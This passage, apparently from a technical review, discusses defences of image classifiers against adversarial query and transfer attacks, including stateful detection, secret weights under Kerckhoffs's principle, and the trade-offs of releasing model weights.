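| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

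The stills made up 29% of the harmless pictures, which explains most of Blacklight's false alarms. Retuning removed the false alarms but let through a third to a half of the attack queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this conflict between catching attacks and sparing honest customers as fundamental to stateful defences. Tracking the scores eases the conflict by adding a second kind of evidence, which the operator can use even if customers see only labels.

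However, the new detector is slow compared with the fastest attacks. It identified attacks on ImageNet after an average of 45 queries, while the Square Attack needed a median of 11 against ResNet-50 in its original tests. Many attacks could therefore finish before the detector had enough images to test. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, a service that receives a million pictures a day would also wrongly flag 60,000 of them, although a service with fewer near-duplicates should have a lower rate.

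Recording queries also raises privacy concerns. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn against storing customers' pictures for longer than necessary, and their detector keeps only a short numerical summary of each one. Blacklight uses hashes, which reveal even less about the pictures.

### When there is no sequence to detect

An attacker who computes noise on a substitute may send the target only one image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks". They suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which also has limits against unfamiliar substitutes and images.

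Stateful detection can still make a transfer attack less effective by preventing repeated attempts. Mamede and colleagues fooled deepfake detectors far more often when they counted the best of many altered versions of a picture than when they counted an average one. An operator who recognises the versions as near-duplicates can reject all but the first. Tracking the scores may not help, because the attacker prepares all the versions in advance without using the target's answers. The scores therefore need not drift, and the detector might classify the batch as a harmless series of camera stills.

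### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A short key is easier to change than a design that has leaked. Blacklight follows this principle. Li, Shan and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew every setting except the salt. The operator replaces the salt whenever the record of past queries is cleared, for example once a day.

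Keeping a classifier's weights secret protects it less well than keeping a key secret protects a cipher. Replacing the weights means training a new model, and noise made for the old one may still fool it. An approximate guess is also far more useful against a classifier, because a substitute model can work even if many of its gradient's signs are wrong, while a cipher key with a few wrong digits decrypts nothing.

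Against Kerckhoffs, one can argue that a partial barrier is still useful. An attacker who has the weights can make an ordinary classifier return almost any class they choose. Noise transferred from another model produces the intended class less reliably, on closed commercial models as well as public ones, so an attacker without the weights can't be sure a given image will work without querying the system, and the operator may record that query.

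The two positions conflict only if the operator treats secrecy as a substitute for robustness. An operator can keep the weights private and still test the model as though an attacker had them, which shows how much protection would remain after a leak.

### Private models with public relatives

Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, with a developer training the published weights further on private data. An attacker who guesses which public model was used can compute noise on it. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular part half as long as the original gradient, the cosine between the public and private gradients is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, so under a Euclidean budget the public model's noise keeps 89% of the white-box effect. If the added part is as long as the original gradient, the noise keeps 71%. Mamede and colleagues found that noise transferred better between deepfake detectors with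 the same kind of pretraining, which shows that a shared origin matters in practice.

A hardened version of the public parent can be a better substitute than the parent itself. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests on SimCLIP, noise made with ordinary CLIP failed, while noise made with another hardened version of CLIP worked almost as well as noise made with SimCLIP itself. Hardening a public model therefore gives an operator some protection against noise made with the parent, but an attacker can harden the same parent in a similar way. Keeping the model's origin and training method secret makes this harder for the attacker, though published papers, job advertisements or the model's characteristic mistakes may reveal them.

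### Releasing the weights

Publishing the weights lets attackers compute exact gradients. They no longer need to estimate them through thousands of queries or hope that noise from a substitute will transfer, and they can test an altered image privately before using it. Rate limits and stateful detection no longer apply, since the operator cannot see what happens on the attacker's computer. Other people's private models also become easier to attack if they are derived from the released one. The release cannot be undone, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

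Publication also lets outsiders find weaknesses that the developer missed or understated. Croce and Hein showed that nearly all the defended models they tested were less robust than reported, and they needed access to the models to do so. Users who trusted the published figures would have overestimated their protection. With only query access, researchers can show that a closed model fails on certain images, but they can't inspect its gradients to learn why or to check whether a defence merely hides the gradients. An operator may also change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the test.

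Supporters of release can add that determined attackers often find a usable substitute anyway, while honest researchers lose the most from secrecy. Opponents can answer that publishing a weakness helps only if someone fixes it, and that people who have downloaded the weights may never install the fix. Hiding the weights of an ordinary classifier that anyone can query adds little protection against untargeted attacks, but it adds more for a hardened model or one that attackers can rarely query.

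A developer can also give the weights to selected outside testers under a confidentiality agreement. The testers can then compute exact gradients without making them public. But the developer chooses who tests the model and may control what they publish, so the public has to trust an evaluation that others can't repeat.
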